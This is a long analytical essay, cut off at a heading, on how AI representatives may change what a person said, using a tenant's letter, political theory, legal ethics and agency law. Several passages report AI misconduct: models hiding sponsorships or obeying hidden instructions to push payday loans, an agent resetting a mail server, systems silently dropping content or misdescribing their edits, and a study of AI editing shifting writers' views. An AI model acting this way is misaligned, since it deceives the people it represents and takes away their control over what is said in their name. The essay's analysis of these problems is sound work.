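# When an AI representative improves on what a person said: faithful representation and consent

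## What it means to represent another person

To represent someone is to speak or act for them when they are not doing so themselves. Lawyers do this in court, and members of parliament do it in a legislature. Language models now do it when they write people's complaints and applications, as do AI agents built to answer e-mail, vote, deliberate or bargain for one particular person. These systems seldom pass on exactly what the person told them. They correct the grammar and soften the tone, and sometimes they drop a point, find a better argument or ask for something different. Such changes can help the person say what they meant, but they can also leave the person answerable for something they never meant. Political theorists and lawyers have long argued about how far a human representative may depart from what the represented person said, and their concepts are the natural place to start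 with AI systems.

The *principal* is the person for whom a representative speaks or acts. An *AI representative* is an AI system that speaks, votes or negotiates for a principal. The *counterpart* is the person, institution or other software agent that the representative addresses. An assistant that decides which of its user's sentences the other side will read raises the question of whether it represents the user well, because, unlike a typewriter, it makes choices about the content of the message. The question arises even if one doubts that software that sends a user's e-mails is a representative at all. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) allows that such an assistant may be only a tool, and holds that in either case the user and the AI do together what the AI "does", if their relationship works as it should.

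### A letter about a boiler

A tenant's boiler has been broken for nine days, and the landlord has ignored three texts about it. The lease forbids pets. The tenant keeps a cat, which the landlord knows nothing about. Late one evening the tenant types the following and asks an AI system to turn it into a letter:

> Nine days with no heating and you can't be bothered to answer three texts. It's freezing in here, even the cat won't come out from under the duvet. Get the boiler fixed by Friday or you can forget about next month's rent. I'm done being polite.

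*Polishing* changes wording or tone while meaning to keep the content:

> The boiler has been broken for nine days, and you have not replied to my three texts. The flat is very cold for me and my cat. Please arrange the repair by Friday. If the boiler is still broken then, I will not pay next month's rent.

An AI representative that polishes a tenant's angry letter to a landlord can keep the complaint, the deadline and the threat but remove the anger. A landlord who reads the original learns that the tenant's patience has run out, while one who reads the polished version might think the tenant would wait another week. So even polishing can change what the counterpart believes.

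*Omission* leaves out something the principal said or would have said:

> The boiler has been broken for nine days, and you have not replied to my three texts. The flat is very cold. Please arrange the repair by Friday. If the boiler is still broken then, I will not pay next month's rent.

Most tenants would be glad to have the cat left out, since the letter would otherwise reveal a breach of the lease to the landlord. Removing the threat about the rent would have been much harder to judge. Depending on local law and the landlord, it would have either taken away the only pressure the tenant chose to apply or spared the tenant an eviction case.

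*Reframing* keeps the principal's conclusion but changes the reasons or emphasis given for it:

> An unheated flat in this weather risks frozen pipes and damp, which would cost you far more than a repair. To protect your property, please have the boiler fixed by Friday. Otherwise I will not pay next month's rent.

The letter keeps the tenant's demand and threat but changes the reason behind them. The tenant was complaining about nine cold days and a landlord who doesn't answer, while the letter is about the landlord's money. The letter may well work better for it. This change is close to substitution, because a new reason is also a new claim. But a remark about pipes doesn't seem to amount to substitution, since any reader can assess it without the tenant's help.

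*Substitution* replaces the principal's position, or adds claims the principal never made:

> I understand that engineers are busy at this time of year. I am happy to wait another two weeks in return for fifteen per cent off next month's rent. My doctor tells me that the cold is bad for my chest.

The tenant offered no such deal and has seen no doctor. Yet this letter might benefit the tenant most of the four, if the landlord agrees, the tenant keeps the flat and the rent goes down. The names of the four changes therefore describe only how the message changed. Whether the tenant has a complaint against the system depends on what a representative owes, a question with two old and opposed answers.

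### Burke and binding instructions

In eighteenth-century Britain, voters sometimes instructed their member of parliament how to vote, and people disagreed about whether he had to obey. When Bristol elected Edmund Burke in 1774, a fellow candidate had just endorsed binding instructions and promised to subordinate his will to the voters'. Burke replied in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that voters' wishes ought to have great weight with a representative, and that he should always prefer their interest to his own. But Burke said a representative also owes his constituents his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion."

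The first of Burke's two arguments for this is about knowledge. He conceded that if government were simply a matter of will, the voters' will ought to be superior. But he took legislation to be a matter of reason and judgement, and it makes little sense to decide before the discussion. An instruction from Bristol fixes the decision beforehand, and the people who issue it may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

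Burke's other argument is that a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation, not just the city that elected him. He told the voters of Bristol that Parliament "is not a congress of ambassadors" who each defend one interest against rival advocates, but the assembly of a single nation with a single interest. If Bristol wanted something evidently opposed to the good of everyone else, he argued, its member should be no more willing than any other to pursue it. This argument would apply even if the voters understood their own interest perfectly.

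Burke's confidence came partly from how he understood interests. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, calls interests in Burke's sense "unattached". Burke wrote of the agricultural interest and hardly ever of the interest of particular farmers. Birmingham elected nobody to parliament, but on Burke's view it still had virtual representation there, because Bristol sent members and both cities belonged to the trading interest. If interests are like that, a well-informed outsider may know a city's interest better than its inhabitants do, and there is little point in asking them. A tenant's interests, by contrast, depend on the particular tenant. An expert on housing could not look up whether the cat matters more to that tenant than the flat.

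Burke acted on his doctrine, notably over trade with Ireland. His constituents in Bristol grew so discontented that he could not have won in 1780, so he withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The editor who recounts this sides with Burke over Bristol on the issues. Even if Burke was right, the voters could not act on their disagreement until an election.

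Defenders of binding instructions argue that constituents send a representative to do something they can understand and might have done themselves, so its purpose is theirs. They answer Burke's worry about the nation by saying that the nation is the sum of its localities. They also ask why towns should elect members separately if no member is supposed to speak for his town.

Political theorists call the representative on this second view a *delegate*, someone who does what the principal has said they want. A *trustee* follows their own judgement of what is good for the principal. Many compromises between the two are possible. A representative might use discretion on routine business but consult the voters before doing anything new, and then obey or resign. Another might act on a best guess about what the voters want until they give an instruction. Recent research applies the two roles to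 language models. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), for example, does so in experiments on AI proxies that vote.

### Pitkin's answer

Pitkin thought much of the disagreement about representation came from people using the word in several senses. She distinguished four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the standard each implies.

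The formalistic view looks at what comes before and after the representative's work: how they obtained the position, and how the represented can punish or remove them. For conduct in between it has no standard. By this measure all four letters to the landlord pass, since the tenant asked the system to write and can stop using it tomorrow. (Agency law does better, because it also marks where a representative oversteps an authorisation, as *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out.)

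On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people they represent, as when people want a parliament to look like the country. The best letter would be the one closest to what the tenant would have written, including the mention of the duvet, and every improvement would count as a loss. On the symbolic view, representation depends on how far the people represented accept the representative as standing for them. This is a weak test for a piece of text, because a tenant may accept a letter because it makes them sound reasonable, or because they never compared it with what they typed.

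The remaining view is substantive representation, in which the representative acts in the interest of the represented and is responsive to them. This view fits letter-writing best, but it reopens the dispute between delegates and trustees, since both can say that they are serving the principal's interests. According to the Encyclopedia, some theorists infer people's best interests from their expressed preferences, while others apply an objective standard.

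Pitkin called this dispute the mandate-independence controversy. She gave a good counterexample to the idea that a representative should settle it by acting as the principal would have acted. Suppose Jones sends someone to a business conference because it will deal with finance and he is bad with numbers. Jones himself would get confused and probably choose wrongly, but nobody would say that his representative has a duty to do the same. The example applies to any system that aims to write just as its user would, because people often ask for help with the things they do badly.

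Pitkin held that both sides are partly right. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she writes that "the represented must be both present and not present". The representative has to act with some independence, or they are only a mouthpiece. But the principal must also be acting through them in some sense, or the representative is merely doing things to somebody. Pitkin concluded that a representative must act in the principal's interest and in a way that is responsive to the principal's wishes. This responsiveness can be potential, so a representative need not wait for an order on every point, as long as the principal is capable of action and judgement and "does not object to what is done in his name."

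A principal's wishes and interests will still sometimes conflict. On her account, a representative who then departs from the principal's wishes must explain why what the principal asked for would not serve the principal's own interests. This requirement sets only outer limits. It rules out a representative who is persistently at odds with the principal and cannot say why, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what counts as good or bad representation within those limits.

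The condition helps sort the possible reasons for changing the tenant's letter. "Your lease forbids pets and the landlord doesn't know about the cat" is the right kind of reason for leaving out the cat, and the tenant would see its force at once. If the tenant could lose the flat over unpaid rent, that is the right kind of reason for dropping the threat, though the tenant may already know the risk and want to take it. "The letter reads better this way" is hardly a reason in terms of the tenant's interests. The system's tendency to avoid confrontational language is even less of one, because it has nothing to do with the tenant.

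However, an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that Pitkin never adequately specifies how to identify the objective interests her account relies on. A representative who gets to decide what the principal's interests are can cite those interests as a reason for nearly any change. This is a worry with human trustees, and a larger one with a language model, because it can write a plausible justification for the substituted letter as easily as it wrote the letter.

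Pitkin's formula also covers only two parties and leaves out the landlord. Later theorists have paid more attention to the audience. Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes how an audience can make someone a group's informal representative by treating that person's statements as the group's own, even if nobody has authorised this. Similarly, the landlord will take what the letter says about the fifteen per cent and the doctor as the tenant's own words, and he'll hold the tenant to them.

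The same literature gives reason to doubt that omission is in itself a betrayal. According to the encyclopedia, representation leaves something out on almost any account. A letter containing everything the tenant might have said would be useless. Suzanne Dovi argues that representation makes some things present and others absent, and that a representative can sometimes advance people's interests by staying silent.

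Michael Saward and other constructivists deny that the principal's position always exists beforehand. They hold that being represented helps to shape people's interests and preferences. Something similar can happen with a letter. A tenant who reads the version about frozen pipes may decide that this was the real point all along. People do find out what they think by reading drafts, so it would be rash to call this a distortion. But the tenant's approval afterwards is imperfect evidence that the letter matched what they thought before.

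### Taking the contrast apart

In *Representation Rethought* (2009), Andrew Rehfeld argues that the distinction between "delegate" and "trustee", treated so far as two ends of a single scale, conflates three separate questions. The first, about aims, is whether the representative seeks the good of all or the good of a part. The second, about the source of judgement, is whether they rely on their own judgement or someone else's. The third, about responsiveness, is how far the prospect of a sanction, usually defeat at the next election, affects what they do. Each question has two basic answers, and the answers can combine freely, which gives eight types of representative instead of two.

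Burke's trustee is one of the eight combinations. He aims at the good of the whole nation, trusts his own judgement and isn't swayed by the threat of losing his seat. The pure delegate is the opposite in all three respects. But a member of parliament could seek only Bristol's advantage and still rely on his own judgement about how to get it. Another could have no fear of the voters and still follow public opinion exactly, because he thinks it right.

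Separating the three questions makes it easier to think about AI representatives, because the answers differ. The aim is largely settled, since the tenant's letter is supposed to serve the tenant. Whose judgement decides is still open, and most of the difficult cases are about this question. As for responsiveness to sanction, a user can reject a draft or cancel a subscription, and the company that trains the model has reason to care if many users do. It is much less clear that the system writing the letter responds to the prospect of either. A critic who complains that an AI system is "acting as a trustee" might be objecting to its use of its own judgement or to the lack of any way to hold it to account, and these objections call for different remedies.

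In *Rethinking Representation*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2003) drew on the practice of American legislators to add three models of representation to the traditional one. In the traditional model, which she calls promissory representation, candidates make promises during a campaign and then keep or break them. In anticipatory representation, legislators act on what they expect voters to approve of at the next election, whatever they promised at the last one. Gyroscopic representatives follow their own principles and common sense. In surrogate representation, legislators represent people outside their own districts, who cannot vote for or against them.

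Anticipatory representation has a counterpart in the boiler case. The tenant was furious when they typed the message at night, but they will live with the consequences a week later, when they are perhaps calmer and perhaps in a dispute over arrears. A system that softens the threat could be serving the later tenant at the expense of the earlier one. Mansbridge counts anticipatory representation as legitimate, but a legislator at least faces the later voters on a fixed date, whereas the calmer tenant may never look at the letter again.

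Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, stresses that gyroscopic representation differs from Burke's trusteeship, though the two are easy to confuse. The word "trustee" implies a hierarchy, since people often set up a financial trust on the assumption that the beneficiary should not control the money. A gyroscopic representative is not above the voters, who stay in charge by choosing someone already inclined to act as they want. Such a representative also need not aim at the national good, since voters could choose one purely to protect a benefit they want for themselves.

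Mansbridge calls the arrangement behind this the selection model. The reasoning is that if you can find an agent who already wants what you want, choosing well is more efficient than watching and punishing afterwards. The agent must want, for its own reasons, to act much as the principal wishes, and the principal must have good information about those reasons or about a record of past conduct that reveals them. Part of Mansbridge's case against tight control is psychological. In one experiment, people who had been paid to solve puzzles did fewer of them once the pay stopped than people who had never been paid. This part of her case doesn't obviously apply to software.

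The two conditions also apply to AI assistants, and they are hard to meet. Someone who picks an AI assistant and lets it write unsupervised is relying on selection. Most people who do this know little about how the assistant behaves when their wishes are unclear, so the information condition fails even if the assistant is well disposed.

Mansbridge argues that accountability remains under selection but takes different forms. In narrative accountability, the representative explains what they did and why, much as the United States Supreme Court publishes its reasons while keeping its deliberations secret. In deliberative accountability, the representative and the principal question each other and find out whether they still agree. This is close to Pitkin's condition about giving reasons, but it usefully adds that the principal can reply.

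### One principal instead of thousands

All of these theories grew up around legislators, and some of their support falls away when a representative has a single principal.

Burke's argument from the nation is the one that most clearly fails to apply to the tenant's letter. The letter has no national common good to serve, and the tenant and landlord are not members of an assembly looking for one together. Their interests are partly opposed, so an AI system writing for the tenant is in the position of an ambassador, which Burke said a member of parliament was not. The landlord is still entitled to honesty, and other people may have claims that limit what anyone should write on the tenant's behalf. But an AI system that drops the tenant's threat to withhold rent because rent strikes are bad for the housing market has taken on a role that nobody gave it.

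The number of people represented also matters. A member for Bristol has thousands of constituents who disagree with one another, so he cannot simply do what they want and must use some discretion. An agent with one principal does not have this justification, though that principal's wishes may still conflict. The tenant wants to punish the landlord but also wants to stay in the flat, and a good letter has to balance the two. Because both wishes are the tenant's, the tenant has the right to decide which matters more.

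A legislature also gives some protection against a bad representative. Mansbridge holds that promissory representation can be judged by looking at each representative and their own voters, while her other three kinds need standards that apply to the whole system. A gyroscopic member with eccentric views may do little harm in a chamber where hundreds of others speak and vote. But the tenant sends only one letter to one landlord, and if it misrepresents the tenant, no other representative can make up for it.

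The biggest difference is that an AI system can often ask the principal. Burke's voters were three hundred miles from the debate, and he could not put each new argument to them before a vote. The tenant is at the keyboard, so the system can mention in a sentence anything it knows that the tenant may have overlooked, such as the clause about pets or the legal risk of withholding rent, and then the tenant has heard the argument too. A representative's superior knowledge justifies telling the principal something, but it is a much weaker justification for acting on that knowledge without telling them.

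Even Burke conceded that in matters of will, the voters' will ought to be superior. Much of a personal letter is a matter of will, including whether to threaten, how much anger to show, and whether to be courteous to someone who hasn't earned it. The tenant might sensibly defer to a system that has read the lease about what it provides, but it is hard to see what expertise would entitle the system to decide that the tenant isn't really done being polite.

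Asking the principal takes time and effort, and it is not always possible. A tenant who has to approve every comma in a letter may save no effort by having an AI write it. An agent in a fast negotiation may have no time to check, and some AI systems speak for people who are absent or dead. In those cases the representative has to rely on what the principal said earlier and on some view of their interests, so the mandate-independence controversy largely applies again.

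## What lawyers and interpreters may change when they speak for others

Court interpreters and lawyers both speak for other people, under long-standing professional rules about how much they may change what those people say. An interpreter may not improve on anything the speaker says, but a lawyer may rewrite almost all of what a client says, as long as the client still makes certain decisions.

### The interpreter's rule

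Fairfax County, Virginia's code for court interpreters requires a complete and accurate interpretation "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written", and forbids adding explanations. The rule applies even when the words don't help the speaker. Indiana Courts require interpreters to convey the speaker's tone and emotions, and to interpret statements that are obscene, rambling or incoherent. The Alaska Court System's *Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* applies the same requirement to apparent misstatements. If a witness says Tuesday but plainly means Wednesday, the interpreter must say Tuesday and leave it to the lawyers to ask about it. By the same reasoning, interpreters should keep hesitations in the English version, since a juror may hear doubt in them.

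The American Translators Association's *Code of Ethics Commentary* (2020), which applies to both translators and interpreters, counts a word-for-word rendering as a failure of accuracy. The aim is to convey the message the speaker intended, with the same emotional impact on the audience. An interpreter who hears an insult has to find an English insult of about the same force. This takes a good deal of judgement about what the speaker meant, but it is not the interpreter's job to decide what would have been wiser to say.

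The commentary to the Fairfax County code gives two reasons for being so strict, one of which is that the proceedings in English must reflect precisely what the person said. Judges and jurors who don't speak the language cannot check the interpretation, and they often decide whether to believe a witness by how the witness answers. If an interpreter tidied up a confused answer, jurors would be judging the witness by the interpreter's composure.

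The other reason is that interpreting should put the person on an equal footing with people who understand English. This also limits how much an interpreter may help, because an English-speaking witness who rambles has no one to edit the testimony. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators' *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities* likewise aims to give people the same access to justice as similarly situated English speakers. Indiana's interpreters may not even simplify a question that they think the witness cannot follow. The witness can ask the court, through the interpreter, for a simpler question, so that everyone in the room knows about the difficulty.

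An AI system that translates for a witness, or summarises an interview for an official who will never hear the recording, is in the interpreter's position because people will treat its output as a record of what the person said. By the interpreter's standard, all four letters about the boiler fail, including the polished one, which left out the tenant's anger. That seems the wrong result for a letter. The tenant wanted to persuade a landlord, not to record how they felt that evening, and people who want help with persuasion usually go to a lawyer.

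### What a lawyer may decide

The American Bar Association, the main professional body for lawyers in the United States, publishes Model Rules that the states adopt in their own versions. Under Rule 1.2(a) in its *ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct, Select Rules*, the client decides the objectives of the representation. The lawyer must consult the client about the means, but may take any action the client has impliedly authorised. Under the rule, only the client can decide to settle a case, and a criminal defendant decides how to plead, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify.

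Lawyers have a lot of discretion under this rule. The State Bar of Michigan treats the choice of motions and witnesses as a tactical decision that lawyers can make without the client's consent, unless it affects the overall objectives. But the D.C. Bar concedes that the line between objectives and means is not always clear. Under its comment on the rule, the lawyer decides technical and tactical questions but should defer to the client about expense and harm to third persons.

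A lawyer writing for the tenant could therefore leave out the cat and bring in the frozen pipes, since both are choices about how to get the boiler fixed. The threat to withhold rent is harder to classify. It is a tactic, but the tenant might be evicted over it, so a careful lawyer would ask before sending or dropping it. The offer to wait two weeks in return for a rent cut is a proposal to settle, which only the tenant can authorise.

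Rule 1.4 also requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and explain matters well enough for them to make informed decisions. Where the rules call for informed consent, as defined in Rule 1.0(e) on the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* page, the client must agree to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. According to *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law*, the association added the term to its rules in 2002 because lawyers already knew it from medicine. A tenant who presses "send" without noticing that the threat is gone has not given informed consent in this sense.

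A lawyer who thinks the client is making a mistake can say so. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor*, the state's version of Rule 2.1, requires lawyers to exercise independent judgement and give candid advice, and lets them raise moral and economic considerations as well as legal ones. They may put unwelcome advice gently, but only as gently "as honesty permits". Burke also wanted representatives to use independent judgement, but a lawyer uses it to advise the client, who then decides.

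Rule 4.1 protects the people on the other side. Washington's version, in Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A lawyer generally need not volunteer relevant facts to an opponent, except where silence would assist a client's crime or fraud and confidentiality does not forbid disclosure. Applying California's version to negotiation, the Bar Association of San Francisco says that claiming a client will not pay more than $100 may be acceptable posturing, but inventing an eyewitness most likely is not. It also warns that silence can sometimes amount to a false statement.

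So a lawyer could leave out any mention of the cat, but could not write that the tenant has kept to every term of the lease, or invent the doctor. The tenant's consent would not make these false statements permissible, because the rule against them protects the landlord.

Listeners' expectations explain much of the contrast between the professions. People know that lawyers argue for their clients, so a landlord who gets a calm letter from a law firm learns nothing about the tenant's temper. When an AI system does the same kind of rewriting in a letter the tenant signs, the landlord may well read it as the tenant's own words.

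### A settlement offer that looks too good to refuse

Suppose the boiler stays broken for most of the winter and the tenant, who lives in a state that follows the Model Rules, sues. The tenant's lawyer estimates a 60 per cent chance of winning about $2,000, so the claim is worth roughly $1,200 before costs. The landlord's lawyer then offers $6,000, open until Friday, on condition that the tenant never talks to anyone about the boiler. The tenant has mentioned that several neighbours have the same boiler and the same trouble with it. The tenant's lawyer thinks no reasonable person would refuse the offer.

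The lawyer still may not accept the offer. The association's comment on Rule 1.4, which appears in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, requires a lawyer who receives a settlement offer to tell the client promptly what it contains. The same comment in the Rhode Island Supreme Court's *R.I. Sup. Ct. R. 1.4* includes exceptions. The lawyer need not ask if the client has already indicated that the proposal will be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it. If the tenant had said in January to take anything above $3,000, the lawyer would not need to ask about the amount. The lawyer would probably still need to ask about the condition of silence, which the tenant had no reason to think of then.

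The lawyer also cannot justify accepting a settlement offer by pointing out how good it is. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Duty to Disclose All Settlement Offers* quotes a 1988 opinion in which the ethics committee of the New York County lawyers' association said that it is not for the lawyer to decide in the first instance whether an offer is in the client's best interests.

So the lawyer phones the tenant and explains the money, the odds, the costs of a trial and what the condition would forbid. The lawyer should also mention alternatives, such as asking for less money without the condition, and is free to say bluntly that refusing would be a mistake. But the tenant may care more about warning the neighbours than about the extra $4,800, and the lawyer's arithmetic can't show that this preference is wrong, because it gave the neighbours no weight. Well-meaning representatives often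 calculate correctly but leave out something the principal cares about.

If the tenant refuses a gag clause, the lawyer can write back to say so without mentioning that the tenant was tempted to accept. But the lawyer would break Rule 4.1 by telling the other side that three neighbours are ready to testify when nobody has asked the neighbours.

### Authority and ratification

The law of agency governs anyone who acts for another person, from estate agents to employees. In the United States it consists mostly of state court decisions, which the American Law Institute summarised in 2006 in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat the Restatement as authoritative.

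Under the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it, based on what the principal has said or done. An agent who misreads an ambiguous instruction in a sensible way still has authority, but being sure that an act will benefit the principal is not enough. Authority also extends to whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A tenant's request to "turn this into a letter" therefore covers grammar and layout, but not giving the landlord another two weeks when the tenant wrote "by Friday".

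Agents must also obey lawful instructions, and Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent who declines to follow one has to tell the principal. Agents must also pass on facts that they know, or have reason to know, the principal would want. Both duties bear on an AI system that would rather not write a threat. If it refuses openly, the tenant can write the sentence themselves, but if it quietly writes something milder, the tenant goes into the dispute believing the landlord has been warned. Rule 1.4 similarly requires lawyers to tell clients about limits on the lawyer's conduct when a client expects help that the rules do not permit.

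*Ratification* is a principal's later approval of an act the agent had no authority to do. The law then treats the act as if it had been authorised from the start. People can ratify by what they do as well as by what they say, for example by keeping the money from a deal. In the settlement example, suppose the lawyer accepts the $6,000 without asking and the tenant pays in the cheque. If nobody has told the tenant about the condition, the tenant has not ratified the promise of silence. Ratification takes the place of an instruction the principal never gave, so it has to be a decision about what the agent actually did, made with knowledge of the material facts.

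This protection has limits. Principals who realise that they don't know the facts and approve anyway take the risk. They must also ratify the whole act or none of it, so the tenant could not keep the $6,000 and reject the silence. The doctrine of *apparent authority* gives the other side some protection too. A principal can be held responsible for an unauthorised act if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had authority.

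The condition about material facts helps in judging whether a user's approval of an AI draft counts as consent. Someone who knows they have only skimmed a draft and sends it anyway has little to complain of. But if the system reports that it has "fixed the tone" when it has also removed the deadline, the user has approved the letter based on a false description. On the Restatement's reasoning, that approval should not count as consent to losing the deadline.

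### Why the provider is a problem

This is an argument by analogy, since AI systems are not agents in the legal sense. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, takes the similar view that no agency relationship arises when a coding tool updates someone's blog, because the tool acts under the user's name.

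Cheong and colleagues think the difficulty would remain even if the law recognised software as a person. Agency law assumes that one party instructs and another acts, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and the developer who built the application, as well as on the user. Law firms give their lawyers orders too, but a lawyer can recognise an order as the firm's and object to it. A provider not only gives orders but also, through training, forms the reasoning the system uses to interpret everyone's instructions, and the user cannot inspect that reasoning.

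*Agents Aren't Agents* illustrates this with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch manuscripts for first-time novelists. The AI would not qualify as a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the agency's, but the AI has nothing to pay damages with, and the developer's instructions override the author's. The only plausible legal agent is therefore LitAI itself, which would have to take full responsibility for what its software does.

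The paper by Cheong and colleagues examines four duties of agents: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Its evidence on loyalty is the most relevant to representation, and includes a study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models that gave shopping advice. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, and some promoted payday loans when hidden instructions told them to. They did this through omission and biased framing, without explicit lies. Omission and biased framing also improve a tenant's letter when they serve the tenant.

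On disclosure, the paper cites research showing that a model's account of its reasoning often does not match how it reached its answer. This is an obstacle to meeting Pitkin's condition that a representative explain departures from the principal's wishes, but it matters less for the duty to inform than Cheong and colleagues suggest. When a settlement offer arrives, the client mainly needs to know what is in it. Likewise, a system can show the tenant the original and new letters side by side, with the removed threat marked, without understanding its own workings.

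The evidence on care and obedience concerns how reliable agents are. The paper reports that one AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single e-mail, and it cites other studies in which agents missed constraints in long or complicated tasks. Cheong and colleagues expect that these failures may look different within a year. Their objection about providers would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

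Cheong and colleagues also argue that undivided loyalty to the user would be dangerous, because a system that ignored its provider's safeguards would help with crimes. This seems true, but it applies to lawyers too. They may not assist fraud or lie to opponents, and people still call them loyal. Limits on loyalty are a problem when they serve the provider's own business or when the user never hears about them. Rule 1.7 addresses the equivalent problem among lawyers. If a lawyer's personal interest creates a significant risk of materially limiting the work for a client, the lawyer may continue only under strict conditions, including the client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. Few users have given an AI provider comparable consent. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers also often use their terms of service to narrow the remedies users would otherwise have.

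### The case for fiduciary duties

A *fiduciary* is someone whom the law requires to put another person's interests first, as doctors and lawyers must. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the companies that develop and deploy AI agents to have this duty in consumer settings, beginning with regulated sectors such as health care and finance. They agree with Cheong and colleagues that existing agency law is inadequate. Courts are unlikely to find an agency relationship, which requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, so legislators or regulators would have to create the duty.

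Their example of a conflict of interest is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy products from other companies' websites. Amazon has reasons to keep customers in its own app and to favour its advertising partners, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs its products against alternatives. The brief sets out four obligations for companies in this position:

- They should disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions.
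- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- They must get the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think that disclosure would be enough. It helps only people who have the time and skill to assess what they read, and an alternative if they dislike it. Users also rarely see the options that an agent passed over. The researchers doubt that private lawsuits would do much either, because the harm is usually small and the victim does not notice it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm users, but it was still a discussion draft in August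 2026.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar position from the design of chatbots, arguing that companies take on the duties of an adviser when they build systems that behave like one. Some object that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that hammers do not give personal guidance on every part of life, and that the duty would fall on the companies in any case. Erickson also answers the objection that such duties are unworkable, noting that law firms and medical practices could have said the same but manage to fulfill theirs.

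The comparison with law firms is weaker than it looks because lawyers can meet a duty of care partly thanks to licensing, malpractice cases and insurance, which have established what a competent lawyer does. Cheong and colleagues stress that AI agents have no such baseline. For now, they want builders to state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries, but they also favour laws that divide responsibility among the companies involved, modelled on the rules for investment advisers. The two camps disagree more about whether to use the word "fiduciary" before the institutions that support it exist than about who should be responsible.

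Another objection is that a fiduciary system might overrule its users for their own good. Erickson answers that it should warn people about risks, refuse only egregious requests and otherwise respect their choices. This works well enough for a chatbot that gives advice, but a system that writes to a landlord for a tenant needs more definite guidance, which the rules for lawyers provide. The system may argue with the tenant as much as candour requires, but what it sends to the landlord should follow the tenant's decision.

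Even then, the four obligations in the Stanford brief deal mostly with money and data. Suppose a company trains its model to avoid confrontation, and the model softens every complaint users ask it to write. The company earns no referral fee, promotes no product and misuses no data, and a letter about a boiler would hardly count as a high-stakes action. A general duty to act in users' best interests might cover this, though the company could reply that polite letters are in everyone's best interests. The lawyers' rule on conflicts is broader because it also applies when responsibilities to a third person limit what the lawyer does for the client, whether or not anyone profits.

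## AI editing that changes what a writer meant

Someone who asks an AI system to fix the grammar of an essay expects the argument to stay the same, and so may not check. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* by observing people write with a chatbot, having models edit old student essays, and comparing human with AI-generated peer reviews. They conclude that language models change what writers mean as well as how they sound, even when the instruction mentions only grammar.

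### One hundred essays about money

The researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to write without AI. The other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, through a chat window as much or as little as they liked.

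In a pilot with eight people, about half let the model do much of the writing, while the rest hardly used it or only asked it for information and criticism. So before analysing the results, the researchers divided the 55 participants into light and heavy users. The 28 light users were those who said the model had produced less than 40 per cent of their text and whose chat logs were consistent with this. They included 12 who refused to generate any of the essay with AI. The other 27 participants were heavy users.

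Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. If, hypothetically, 30 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 51 in every 100 heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without AI, and struggled about as much with the writing. Light users gave much the same answers as the unaided group.

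This comparison is hard to interpret because participants chose how much to use the chat window, even though access to it was assigned at random. Someone with no strong view about money may be more inclined to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Light users' similarity to the unaided group fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that the model flattened people's opinions.

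The researchers also did not record what the heavy users thought beforehand, since the questionnaire before the essay asked about AI and writing habits but not about money and happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-generated essays fail to convey their users' actual opinions, but a sample essay in their appendix suggests otherwise. Its author asked the model for an introduction with the thesis that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness, so the essay was balanced because its author wanted it to be. Another participant gave the model the essay question, got an answer that covered both sides, and then requested an "objective" opening and a "subjective" paragraph. This participant never told the model their own view, so it's hard to say whether the essay misrepresents them.

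The finding about voice does not have this problem, since participants could judge for themselves whether an essay sounded like them. It is also less surprising, because a model had written much of the text.

### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

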